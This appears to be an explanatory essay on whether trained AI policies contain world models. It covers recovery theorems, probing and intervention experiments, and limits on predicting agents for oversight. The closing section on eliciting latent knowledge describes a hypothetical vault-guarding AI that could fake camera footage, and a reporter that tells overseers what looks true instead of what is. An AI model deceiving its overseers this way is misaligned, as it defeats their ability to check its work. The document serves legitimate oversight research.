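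Each goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or several sequences joined by "or", of which the agent must complete at least one. The *depth* of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent's *failure rate*, measured against the best possible policy, must be at most δ. If the best policy would achieve a goal half the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 45 per cent of the time. The theorem requires this for every goal up to a certain depth, although the proof uses only a small selection of them.

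When a goal contains an "or", the agent's choice between the options is informative. If a competent maintenance robot has the goal of repairing a machine or fetching an engineer, and it goes to look for the engineer, an observer learns that this is probably the surer way to succeed. The proof uses goals with a similar choice, but the better option depends on a single probability.

Suppose the junction robot's wheels sometimes slip, and an outsider wants to know how often a left turn at the junction takes it to the storeroom. The outsider gives the robot this goal:

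- *either* start by moving forward, then turn left at the junction ten times, reaching the storeroom on at most *k* of those occasions;
- *or* start by reversing, then turn left at the junction ten times, reaching the storeroom on more than *k* of those occasions.

The robot has no time limit for returning to the junction between turns. Its only important decision is its first move, which commits it to one of the two outcomes. If the true probability of reaching the storeroom is 0.8, the chances are as follows.

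| *k* | At most *k* arrivals | More than *k* arrivals | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | Reverse |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 | Reverse |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Move forward |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 | Move forward |

As the outsider raises *k* from 0 to 10, the robot's choice switches at 8, and 8/10 is the true probability. The exact match is partly luck, because any true probability between about 0.74 and 0.84 would produce the same switch. The method also works for an imperfect robot. When *k* is 8, the worse option succeeds only about 60 per cent as often as the better one, so a robot with a failure rate of 0.3 could not choose it and would also have to switch at 8.

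The outsider can get a more precise answer by asking for more visits to the junction. For a true probability *p*, an estimate *p̂* and goal depth *D*, Richens and colleagues prove that

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(D-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Each visit adds two steps to the sequence, one for the turn and one for its result, and the opening move adds one more, so 50 visits give a depth of 101. With *p* = 0.8 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is √(0.32 ÷ 90), or about 0.06, so the estimate must lie between about 0.74 and 0.86.

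Depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that does only a tenth as well as the best possible policy has δ = 0.9, but at depth 1,001 the bound is again about 0.06. So an agent that achieves very long goals, even at a modest rate, must have a policy that reflects its environment accurately.

The theorem guarantees much less about rare events. If the left turn damages the robot one time in a hundred, the error bound at depth 101 and δ = 0.1 is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. The agent could behave as though the damage never happened and still be as competent as the theorem requires. This matters for oversight because overseers may most want to learn about rare failures.

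### The experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action in each state could lead to at most five different states. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. They then queried each agent's policy and compared the estimated probabilities with the true ones.

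More experience produced more accurate estimates. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for those with 10,000. For the most experienced agents, increasing the depth from 10 to 50 cut the error from 0.066 to 0.034, but increasing it to 600 cut it only to 0.031. Much of the remaining error was probably the agents' own. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times, and estimating a probability of 0.2 by counting outcomes in 100 trials gives an average error of about 0.03.

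All the agents failed completely on some goals, so they did not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The procedure still worked because the agents did well on average. This is encouraging for using it on real systems, which are bound to do badly on some goals.

But every agent in the experiment was model-based, meaning that it learned an explicit model from its experience and used it to plan. The recovery procedure had access only to the agents' choices. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one, but not that model-free training produces policies good enough for the procedure to work.

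### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues also prove that some agents need no world model. They call an agent *myopic* if it handles only goals that it must achieve with its next action. They show that even if such an agent is perfect, an outsider cannot use its policy to put any limits on a transition probability.

If turning left and turning right are equally likely to take the robot to the storeroom, a robot that always turns left does as well as possible, whether that probability is 0.1 or 0.9. The outsider learns that left is at least as good as right, but not how good either is. A myopic policy can therefore contain a ranking of actions without containing anything that predicts their results. Goals with many steps reveal more because they let the outsider compare the left turn with a different standard for each value of *k*.

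This fits Brooks's robots well, because a layer that steers away from the nearest obstacle only has to pick the better direction at that moment. The theorem about general agents applies instead to a machine that can take on a new long-term goal and choose the right first action.

### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise their choices, as many trained policies do. The outsider now compares the probabilities of the two opening moves and finds the point where the agent starts to favour the other one. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin over every either-or goal would achieve at least half the best possible success rate, and the outsider would learn nothing from its choices. The guarantee is also weaker.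 For 50 visits, a true probability of 0.8 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound rises from about 0.06 to about 0.10.

The goals in the original proof are also unwieldy. Written out in full, the goal with 50 visits lists every possible sequence of arrivals and misses, more than a quadrillion in all. Cifuentes shows that goals with only two sequences are enough. For example, an agent could choose between reaching the storeroom seven times in a row and missing it once. If the true probability of reaching it is 0.8, the seven arrivals have a chance of 0.21 and the single miss has a chance of 0.20, so a perfect agent chooses the arrivals. With eight arrivals, the chance drops to 0.17 and the agent chooses the miss. It would switch between seven and eight arrivals only if the probability were between about 0.80 and 0.81.

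The most surprising extension is to agents that cannot see what state they are in. The theorem holds even if every place in the building looks identical to the robot, because Cifuentes still defines the goals in terms of true states. A blind robot only has to get its opening bet right. After that first move, it can wander at random, turning left now and then, and with no time limit it will eventually make enough left turns at the junction. It may achieve the goal without being able to tell that it has done so.

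The result would probably not hold if the setting changed slightly. Cifuentes points out that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false, because wandering at random would no longer be the best policy. If the goals concerned what the robot observes and everything looked the same, the best policy would not depend on the transition probabilities. In the blind case, the robot's "world model" is only a set of well-judged bets and includes nothing about where things are.

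Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, approaches hidden states differently, by asking what an agent must be able to predict about its future observations. The agent bets on whether a certain observation will follow a certain series of actions. Even perfect answers to yes-or-no bets do not reveal the agent's probabilities, because an agent that thinks a door is 60 per cent likely to open bets the same way as one that thinks it is 90 per cent likely. To find the probability, an outsider has to offer a choice between a bet on the door and a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning, and vary that chance until the agent switches its choice. With ten tickets and an agent that always chooses correctly, the root-mean-square error of the estimates is at most 0.05.

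Nayebi also proves that doing well can require memory. Suppose a robot in front of a closed door has seen somebody either lock it or unlock it, and its camera image is now the same in both cases. If the door is 10 per cent likely to open after being locked and 90 per cent likely after being unlocked, a robot that remembers neither event has to bet the same way in both cases. It will win 50 per cent of its bets on average, when it could have won 90 per cent. So a robot that does well must be in different internal states in the two cases. This result reveals more about the inside of a policy than the recovery theorems do, but the two states might still be separate entries in a table, with nothing shared among the many bets that depend on the lock.

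Both of these results require good performance only on average, as does Nayebi's version of the original theorem for environments that the agent can see in full. That version therefore covers agents like those in the experiment, which failed completely at some goals. But its error bound cannot fall below a level set by the agent's average shortfall, however many visits the goals involve. All the guarantees cover only distinctions that the goals test. If no goal depends on whether a line sags, no theorem of this kind can show that a policy distinguishes a sagging line from a sound one.

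### Coping with changed environments

The theorem about general agents concerns new goals in an unchanged environment. Richens and Everitt had earlier studied agents whose goal stays the same while the environment changes. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but cannot experiment on the patients to find out its effects. To keep making good decisions in this ward, and in many others with different changes, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms.

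Richens and Everitt prove that if a decision maker makes good decisions under a large enough set of such changes, an outsider can work out an approximate causal model from those decisions. As in the search for the right *k*, the outsider considers mixtures of two changes, for example wards where different proportions of patients have had the treatment, and finds the proportion at which the best decision switches. Each switching point is evidence about the underlying probabilities, and together the points determine which variables cause which. If the decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, the model is slightly less accurate and may miss some weak causal links.

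Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to changed environments requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose a warning light comes on whenever a door locks. A robot could pursue any goal in the building knowing only that the light and the lock change together. To adapt after someone cuts the wire to the light, the robot would also need to know that the lock controls the light, not the other way round.

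The causal theorem holds only under narrow conditions, though. The decision maker has to decide well despite changes to every variable in the environment, which most people could not do in their own jobs. The proof also covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as a diagnosis or a forecast, and not those of a robot moving through a building. Richens and Everitt adopted this restriction mainly to simplify the proof, so they expect that others can remove it.

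### Policies with a single reward

None of these theorems implies that a policy trained for one reward has a world model. The grid policy does not take goals as input, so an outsider cannot give it a choice between two outcomes. The junction robot's table does not take goals either, and its entries may fit many different buildings.

A policy with a single reward still carries some information about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that the best possible policy for any reward that is not the same everywhere carries *n* log *m* bits of this information, for *n* states with *m* possible actions in each. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, just enough to record which action the policy takes in each state. A full world model of the same environment would have 2,000 transition probabilities, one for each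 combination of state, action and next state, or about 43 for every bit the policy carries.

A language-model agent is a better candidate for the general theorem because it accepts goals in words. It also chooses partly at random and sees only part of its environment, but the extensions allow for both. Before applying the theorem, someone would have to show that the agent performs well enough on long either-or goals of the right kind, and a high score on ordinary tasks does not show this.

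### What it means for a policy to contain a model

Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that an outsider can calculate a model from the policy. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses this model, for example to plan, and that they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows.

A lookup table illustrates the gap. Suppose it lists the right opening move for every either-or goal about the 20-state environment. With ten visits there are 11 values of *k* for each of the 2,000 transitions, so the table has 22,000 entries for each starting state. For the left turn at the junction, it lists "reverse" for every *k* up to 7 and "move forward" from 8 upwards. The outsider's procedure would recover an accurate model of the environment from this table. Yet the number 0.8 appears nowhere in it, and nothing in it plays the role of that number, since changing one entry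 would leave the others the same.

So the theorem shows that information can be recovered from the policy, but not that the policy has tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, which requires a common cause behind the whole family of choices. A network of limited size that handles billions of different goals probably doesn't store a separate answer to each, and a compact internal model might be the only practical way for it to succeed. The proof doesn't establish this, because it sets no limit on the network's size. Testing whether a policy has such a model requires looking inside it, for example with probes that read features from its activations.

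Under the basic definition of Fagin and colleagues, the policy knows the approximate probability, because the probability lies within the stated range in every environment where the policy would be as competent as the theorem requires. But under the same definition, a lock knows the prime factors of its combination. Much of the knowledge can also come from the analyst, who has to assume that the policy is competent before inferring anything from its choices.

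The recovered model also describes the real environment, not necessarily the environment as the agent takes it to be. Richens and colleagues note that if we instead assume the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model, the same procedure would recover that model, mistakes included. But this assumption already presupposes that the agent has a model, which is what was in question.

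The theorem could still be useful to overseers where an AI system has learned to act in an environment that people don't understand. Overseers could then learn something new about that environment from the system's competent responses to either-or goals. However, they would have to state the goals in terms of particular states, so they could ask about a sagging line only if they had already thought that sagging might matter.

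### Predicting what a policy will do next

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves limits on how well an overseer can predict what a policy will do from its observed behaviour, even if the overseer sets aside the question of what the policy knows. The paper assumes that a world model guides the agent, that this model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment, and that the agent picks the decision its model rates best. It also assumes that the observer knows the agent's goal and has seen what each decision leads to. Although these assumptions favour the observer, they still leave much about the agent's future behaviour uncertain.

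Their example is a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure also affects whether a patient does well. Suppose doctors want to use the system for patients who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a healthy level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models, here called A and B, that agree exactly about ordinary patients but disagree about these new ones:

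| Patients who do well | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, by either model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the drug, by model A | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the drug, by model B | 80% | 40% |

A system with either model would give ordinary patients the second treatment. For patients on the drug, a system with model A would still give the second treatment, while one with model B would give the first. An observer who has seen the system treat only ordinary patients, however many, cannot know which treatment it will give to patients on the drug.

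An observer can sometimes rule out a decision the system might make, and Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when this is possible. The condition is easier to meet if many patients in training already had the blood pressure that the drug produces, and seeing the system work in several environments narrows the possibilities further. But if the system learns only that something about blood pressure will be different, not how, no past behaviour can rule out any decision.

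Some of an agent's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour even when the environment stays the same. One is whether the agent considers its decisions fair, meaning that a patient could expect the same result if they had belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour is compatible with the belief that a decision is perfectly fair and with the belief that it is very unfair. Behaviour does put some limits on how much harm the agent thinks its decisions cause, compared with a default decision.

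These limits are consistent with the theorem about general agents. An outsider who recovers a model from a policy learns how the present environment responds to actions, while Bellot and colleagues ask what the agent will do in a different environment, for example after the grid's meter is replaced. If the overseers have only watched the policy work with the old meter, its record may fit several models that lead to different actions with the new one. Watching it act in a simulated environment, such as one with a different meter error, can rule out some of those models.

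## Experiments on the behaviour and internals of trained policies

Different internal models can produce the same behaviour, so researchers also look inside trained networks. A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to predict one feature of the world from a network's *activations*, the numbers its units pass on as it runs. In an *intervention*, researchers change those activations, or the network's input, and observe how the output changes. If a probe can predict from a delivery robot's activations whether a door is locked, the activations contain that information. If an experimenter then edits the activations to match an unlocked door and the robot heads for that door, its route depends on the information.

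### What a probe may supply by itself

A probe can learn to compute a feature that the network itself has not computed. For example, if the first layer of a network only copies the camera image, a large enough probe on that layer could still learn to recognise locked doors. Researchers therefore usually restrict probes to simple functions, such as a weighted sum of the activations. But a network has so many activations that some weighted sum may match a simple feature of the world that the network never uses.

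Li and colleagues built their definition of a world model to deal with these problems. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera. They divide its network in two, so that the first half turns the image into activations and the second half turns the activations into motor commands. The activations contain a world model if a simple function of them gives the robot's place on a floor plan:

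$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

Here *w* is the real room, α is the camera, *f*₁ is the first half of the network, *g* is the probe, and φ assigns each state of the room its place on the plan. Li and colleagues then add conditions to exclude trivial cases:

- The model is *learned* if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input.
- It is *emergent* if no simple function could read it from the output, because otherwise the task itself forces the network to represent it.
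- It is *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output.

A probe can easily succeed without meeting the first condition. Counts of which words occur together in ordinary text already contain rough information about many things, including geography. A probe that finds the locations of cities in a language model's activations may therefore be recovering information that was just as easy to read from the text. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters and see whether it does as well.

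Testing the third condition requires an intervention. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and found one unit whose activity indicated whether a review was favourable. Fixing the unit at one value made the network write favourable text, and fixing it at another made the text unfavourable. The unit determined the tone but not the next character, so it was only part of what produced the output.

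Other researchers use the term "world model" far more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that even a policy can be viewed as containing an implicit model of the world.

A representation of the world is not necessarily a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for calling a representation inside a language model belief-like, each of which the representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree. *Accuracy* means the representation is mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer. *Coherence* means it treats logically related statements consistently, for example by not marking both a statement and its negation as true. *Uniformity* means the same method of reading it works across subjects. *Use* means the model relies on it to produce text, in the way one relies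 on a belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein had learned from an earlier failure that accuracy is not enough. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, which did well on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had evidently detected something that only correlated with truth in the original statements.

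The criteria of accuracy and use apply to a steering network without modification, and uniformity could mean that one probe works in every building. Coherence is harder to test because the network does not process statements that an experimenter could negate or combine. A probe that passes its controls shows only that information can be recovered from the network. To establish tacit knowledge, an experimenter has to show that one internal state causes a whole family of related behaviours, as Davies's conditions require.

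### A frozen network that goes on learning

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) used a model-free method to train a *recurrent* network, which has a memory because it carries activations forward from one step to the next. They trained it on many versions of a game with two levers. The levers' chances of paying out changed with each version, and the network received its last action and reward as input. They then froze its parameters and tested it on new versions. The network tried both levers and settled on the better one about as efficiently as standard algorithms for this problem.

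The frozen network was therefore learning through changes in its activations, using a procedure it had acquired during the original training. This procedure suited the training games. In one set of games, the two levers' chances of reward always added up to 1, so a loss on the left lever was also evidence in favour of the right one. A network trained on those games found the better lever faster. In another experiment, the network adjusted its estimates more quickly when the chances changed often, as people do, and 37 per cent of its units tracked how changeable the game was.

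Wang and colleagues also trained such a network on the two-step task, which separates planning from simple reinforcement by what players do after a rare transition. The network's choices had the planner's pattern, although its training was model-free. But habits can imitate planning in this task, as Akam and colleagues pointed out. If symbol A usually led to the pink screen throughout training and B to the blue one, these four would be enough:

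| Last round | Next choice |
|---|---|
| Win on pink | A |
| Win on blue | B |
| No win on pink | B |
| No win on blue | A |

The network's memory held all the information these habits require. An outsider could work out from its choices which symbol usually leads to which screen, but this shows only that the information is recoverable from the behaviour, not that the network represents the transitions and uses that representation to choose. The units that tracked changeability don't settle the question either, because a correlation doesn't show that the network's choices depended on those units. Ji-An and Mattar (2022) examined what such networks learn in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*

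### Maps in blind navigators

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, looked for a map in a network whose task would be easier with one. They trained simulated robots to reach a given point, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west of the start, in digital copies of real houses. The robots had no camera or touch sensor and sensed only their own movement. They earned reward for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it. The network controlling them was a general-purpose recurrent network with no component designed for maps.

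In houses they had never entered, the robots reached the goal 95.1 per cent of the time. Their paths scored 62.9 per cent for efficiency, on a scale where 100 means always succeeding by the shortest route. A simple program that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits scored 46 per cent on the same scale, even though the researchers gave it the direction to turn at each wall.

This performance depended on memory. Robots that could use only the latest observation almost never succeeded, and performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps. The memory also held information about collisions. A linear probe predicted with 98 per cent accuracy whether the last move had hit something, and with 96 per cent accuracy from just 10 of the network's 3,072 memory values. No single observation contains this information, because detecting a collision requires comparing the robot's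 current position with its previous one.

To find out what else the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues let one robot find its way to a goal, then gave its final memory to a second robot starting the same trip. The second robot scored 85.0 per cent for efficiency, 22 points more than the first, and cut out many of the first one's detours. It did equally well on the trip back from the goal to the start. Second robots that started with an empty memory, or with one that an untrained network had formed along the same path, scored about 13 points lower. So only about 13 of the 22 points can be credited to what the first robot had stored.

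The researchers also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the trained robot's memory. They scored each plan by dividing the area where the predicted and true open space overlapped by the total area the two covered. The average score was 32.5 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent when the network used an untrained robot's memory. The network could predict some walls from typical house layouts, but it could do that with either memory, so the difference came from what the trained robot had stored.

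A more demanding test of whether the map was learned would give the drawing network the complete record of where the robot had walked. That record already shows much of the open space, so the network might draw an equally accurate plan from it. The existing comparison shows that training made the robot preserve spatial information, but not that the robot worked out anything beyond what its path already revealed. For the first robot, then, the evidence shows only that the map is recoverable. The transplant is some evidence of tacit knowledge in the second robot, because the same stored state improved its routes in both directions. But the second robot had been trained to use such memories, and nobody tested whether altering one wall in the memory would change its route.

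### Success without a map, and failure

Small changes to the training removed the evidence for maps. Wijmans and colleagues trained one blind robot in a single house with a fixed coordinate system. It succeeded on every trip in that house but on none in new houses, because it had memorised the paths. Tests in the training house alone would have made it look like the better navigator.

They also tried to draw floor plans from the memories of robots with depth cameras, and found no conclusive evidence that this was possible. They suspect that a harder task leaves a network fewer simple ways to succeed, which makes a map more useful. This fits Brooks's view that a robot doesn't need to store what it can sense when needed. A more capable policy may therefore contain less for a probe to find.

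Model-free training sometimes fails to produce good behaviour. In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) put agents in a world with two patches of apples. The reward per step falls by about 1 per cent with each step an agent stays in a patch, so it has to decide when to leave for the other patch. By their formula, the best stay is about 24 steps if the patches are 3 squares apart and about 40 if they are 9 apart.

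A model-based agent stayed for close to the best length of time at all four distances tested. A model-free agent did not do so at any of them, and on average it stayed longest where it should have left soonest. A second model-free method did not learn the task. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the difference to the world model, but they tuned none of the methods and trained each for only 1.5 million steps. Their result is a reason not to assume that reward alone will produce foresight, but it does not show that model-free training could never produce it on this task.

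### Plans in a Sokoban network

The best evidence that model-free training can produce something like planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that plays on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board.

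The researchers proposed that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction, and whether the player would step onto it and from where. For each square, a probe used 32 numbers to choose among five answers (the four directions and "never"), so it had only 160 parameters, far too few to solve the puzzle by itself. These probes still predicted the network's future moves far better than similar probes that read the board directly.

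Bush and colleagues then used the probes to edit the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long route, in which the network normally took the short one. They added the pattern that the probe associated with "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and also added the pattern for the first step of the long route. They counted a test as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

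| Where the network had two routes | Success with the probe's patterns | Success with random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| For the player | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| For a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. The random patterns' effects varied widely, so their averages are rough, but the probe's patterns clearly had a larger effect.

The plans also improved when the network had more time to compute. Making the player stand still for the first five moves gave the network 15 extra passes through its layers, and the probes' predictions from its activations became steadily more accurate. During training, the network began to solve more levels with extra time as the plans that the probes could detect emerged.

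Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined another network of the same design and often didn't need a probe, because many of its channels stood directly for a move. A *channel* is one of the 32 numbers for each square, taken across the whole board. High activity on a square in a "push right" channel meant that a box on that square would later go right. When the researchers erased what these 59 "path channels" had carried over from the previous step, the network's success rate dropped by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while doing it to a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

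These channels also gave better control than probes. Taufeeque and colleagues made the network choose a different move 53.2 per cent of the time by editing the channels for the player's path, compared with 20.7 per cent using a probe. For box paths the difference was smaller, 86.3 against 82.5 per cent. They concluded that the probes had given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. Even a probe that passes an intervention test may therefore give an imprecise account of what the network uses.

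The network builds paths through the connections between its channels. Activity for "push right" on one square spreads to the next square on the right, which is where the push would take the box. Paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. A wall produces negative activity, which travels back along the path and erases it, so another route can replace it. The researchers call this part of a model of how actions change the world. When they strengthened the path-extending connections by a factor of 1.4, a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level.

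This is tacit knowledge, and it includes some information about what moves do. The same connections produce plans in many different levels, and changing them has the effect one would predict. This generality comes partly from the network's design, though. The network is *convolutional*, meaning that it applies the same parameters to every square, so a rule it learns in training for one square automatically applies to the others.

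The channels meet some of the standards for beliefs. They are accurate, the network uses them, and each channel means the same thing on every square of the board. They also have a rough counterpart to coherence, because the strongest direction on a square suppresses the others. When the researchers cut the connections between two competing directions, both plans stayed active. But a channel that predicts the network's own next push is more like an intention than a belief about the world. The network also uses the information only to play Sokoban, so it isn't available knowledge.

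The network usually takes the shorter of two paths because the two ends of that path meet first. Its path channels do not represent length. Taufeeque and colleagues used this fact to make the network take the longer path. Without examining the internals, an observer might mistake the network's goal and infer that it calculates the total penalty for each path, since each move reduces the reward by 0.1.

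They found the same mechanisms in four other networks of this design. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man. It is still unknown whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

### Do intervention tests assume their conclusion?

Richens and colleagues object that intervention tests may be circular. To predict the effect of changing a feature, an experimenter has to assume that the agent uses the feature in a particular way, for instance to plan a route. If the test makes sense only for an agent that plans with a model, passing it can't independently prove that the agent plans with one.

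The objection is strongest when almost any change in behaviour would count as confirmation. The prediction in the Sokoban tests was specific, because the network had to solve the level by one particular route. That prediction could have failed, and for boxes it often did. The experiments therefore tested the hypothesis that the network plans, and random patterns gave a rough estimate of how often the result would occur if the probe had found nothing.

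If an intervention has no effect, the network may lack the feature or use it in a way that nobody considered. If the intervention works, it may have changed the next move directly without altering any plan. Tracing the network's connections helps with this second problem because it reveals how a path forms before anyone intervenes. Richens and colleagues avoid assumptions about how the network uses a feature by recovering a model from choices alone, but they have to assume that the agent is competent.

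### Testing a critic on altered scenes

Experimenters can also intervene on the input. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) does this in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The player gathers materials, makes tools, fights creatures and looks for a diamond on a map that changes every episode. It receives a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each of 22 achievements, plus 0.1 for every point of health it gains and −0.1 for every point it loses.

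The researchers trained an agent for 10 billion steps with PPO, a policy-gradient method. PPO also trains a *critic*, a network that learns the value function. They wanted to know whether the critic had learned the rules of the game or only which objects tend to accompany reward. For example, the player can collect a diamond only with an iron pickaxe, so a diamond should add little to a scene's value if the player doesn't have that pickaxe.

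They took the moment just before the player first collected a diamond in an episode and made four versions of it, with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe. They left out scenes where the player held the materials for a new pickaxe. If the critic had learned that collecting a diamond requires the pickaxe, it should give the highest value to the version with both. They tested the rule that iron requires a stone pickaxe in the same way. For the rule that only ripe plants are edible, they compared a ripe plant with an unripe one.

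| Rule | Scenes ranked as the rule predicts | Success rate | Rate for random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond needs an iron pickaxe | 3,330 of 3,483 | 95.6% | 25% |
| Iron needs a stone pickaxe | 5,757 of 6,567 | 87.7% | 25% |
| Only a ripe plant is edible | 1,870 of 1,883 | 99.3% | 50% |

These rates are far above chance, but a critic could achieve them without having learned the rules. A critic that added 0.5 for a visible diamond and 0.2 for an iron pickaxe would score the four versions 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so it would always rank the one with both first. A better test would measure whether the diamond adds *more* value when the player has the pickaxe. The plant test has a similar weakness, because a critic could pass it just by associating the look of a ripe plant with reward.

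Naderi and colleagues ran the better kind of test for water and food. They varied the player's health, its internal water level and whether any water was in view, and measured how much the visible water added to the critic's value estimate. In 82.3 per cent of scenes, it added most when both health and the internal water level were low. The figure for food was 83.2 per cent. A fixed bonus for water could not produce this result, so it is stronger evidence that the critic combines facts, although the combination concerns what the player needs and not what a tool can do.

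The critic also relied on a shortcut. Its estimates started high and fell towards zero as the player ran out of achievements to unlock, but the agent had no memory for counting them. The researchers suspected that it used the player's inventory as a proxy for progress. They swapped inventories between an early and a late scene from each episode. In 89.1 per cent of cases, the critic gave both scenes a lower value with the later inventory than with the earlier one.

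This shortcut makes it less likely that the critic simply adds a bonus for the pickaxe, because extra items usually lower the value. The shortcut can also hide a rule the critic has learned. The player needs a wooden pickaxe to collect stone, yet the critic typically gave a lower value to a scene with stone and the pickaxe than to one with stone alone. Stone is so common that one more piece is worth little, and the pickaxe indicates that the player has already earned some rewards. This test therefore cannot show whether the critic learned the rule about stone.

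The agent collected the diamond in 35 per cent of 10,000 episodes, but it ended 69 per cent of them by walking into lava. Naderi and colleagues trace this to the reward. Walking into lava ends the episode without a penalty, while an agent slowly dying of hunger or thirst loses 0.1 for each point of health. Recovering health doesn't fully make up for losing it, because later rewards count for less. With their discount factor of 0.99, losing a point and regaining it 20 steps later is worth −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.82, or about −0.02. Once few achievements are left, ending the episode can give the agent a higher expected total reward than continuing.

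Just before the player entered lava, its food, water or energy was nearly exhausted in 99.2 per cent of cases, and the critic's estimate was negative in 71.8 per cent. The researchers then trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying. It stopped ending its episodes in lava and became better at collecting diamonds and eating plants. This result is better evidence for the explanation than the critic's estimates, though it comes from one training run with the penalty and one without.

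In the other 28 per cent of cases, the player walked into lava although the critic did not predict a loss. This can happen because the policy, not the critic, chooses the moves. PPO uses the critic during training to judge whether an action turned out better than expected, but deleting the critic's output from the finished agent would not change its actions.

The experiments show that information about the game can be recovered from the critic, in the cases where the tests rule out simpler explanations. They do not show that the policy has tacit knowledge, and they did not test whether a single internal state underlies the critic's estimates. To test the policy, an experimenter could take the iron pickaxe away and see whether the player still tries to mine the diamond. All the scenes came from one trained agent. Those for the three rules came from just before it succeeded, so they reveal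 little about how the critic judges a diamond on the far side of a lake.

An overseer with access to a critic could still alter scenes to find out what raises or lowers the critic's estimates, including shortcuts such as the inventory. But the critic estimates only expected reward, and the policy may be responding to something else.

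## Whether elicitation schemes can apply to a policy that predicts nothing

Probes and interventions test for features that somebody has already thought to look for. An elicitation scheme would instead let overseers ask a system directly. The best-known account of how this could work assumes that the system predicts the future, so the account may not apply to a policy that only chooses actions.

### The vault and its reporter

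*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The building has too many sensors and moving parts for people to operate. The system's main component is a *predictor*, which takes a camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record next. The system runs many sequences through the predictor and, of those it tries, carries out the one whose predicted video people would judge best.

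The best-looking video may come from a sequence of actions that puts a fake diamond on the pedestal or a picture in front of the camera. More cameras would help only until the system found a sequence that faked the view from all of them. Christiano and colleagues would rather add a reporter that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers could train the reporter on simple cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in cases that people cannot follow.

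At least two reporters would do equally well in that training. A *direct translator* converts what the predictor represents into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* uses only the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe. They give the same answers in simple cases, but if a robber leaves a convincing fake and the reporters are asked whether the diamond is in the vault, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

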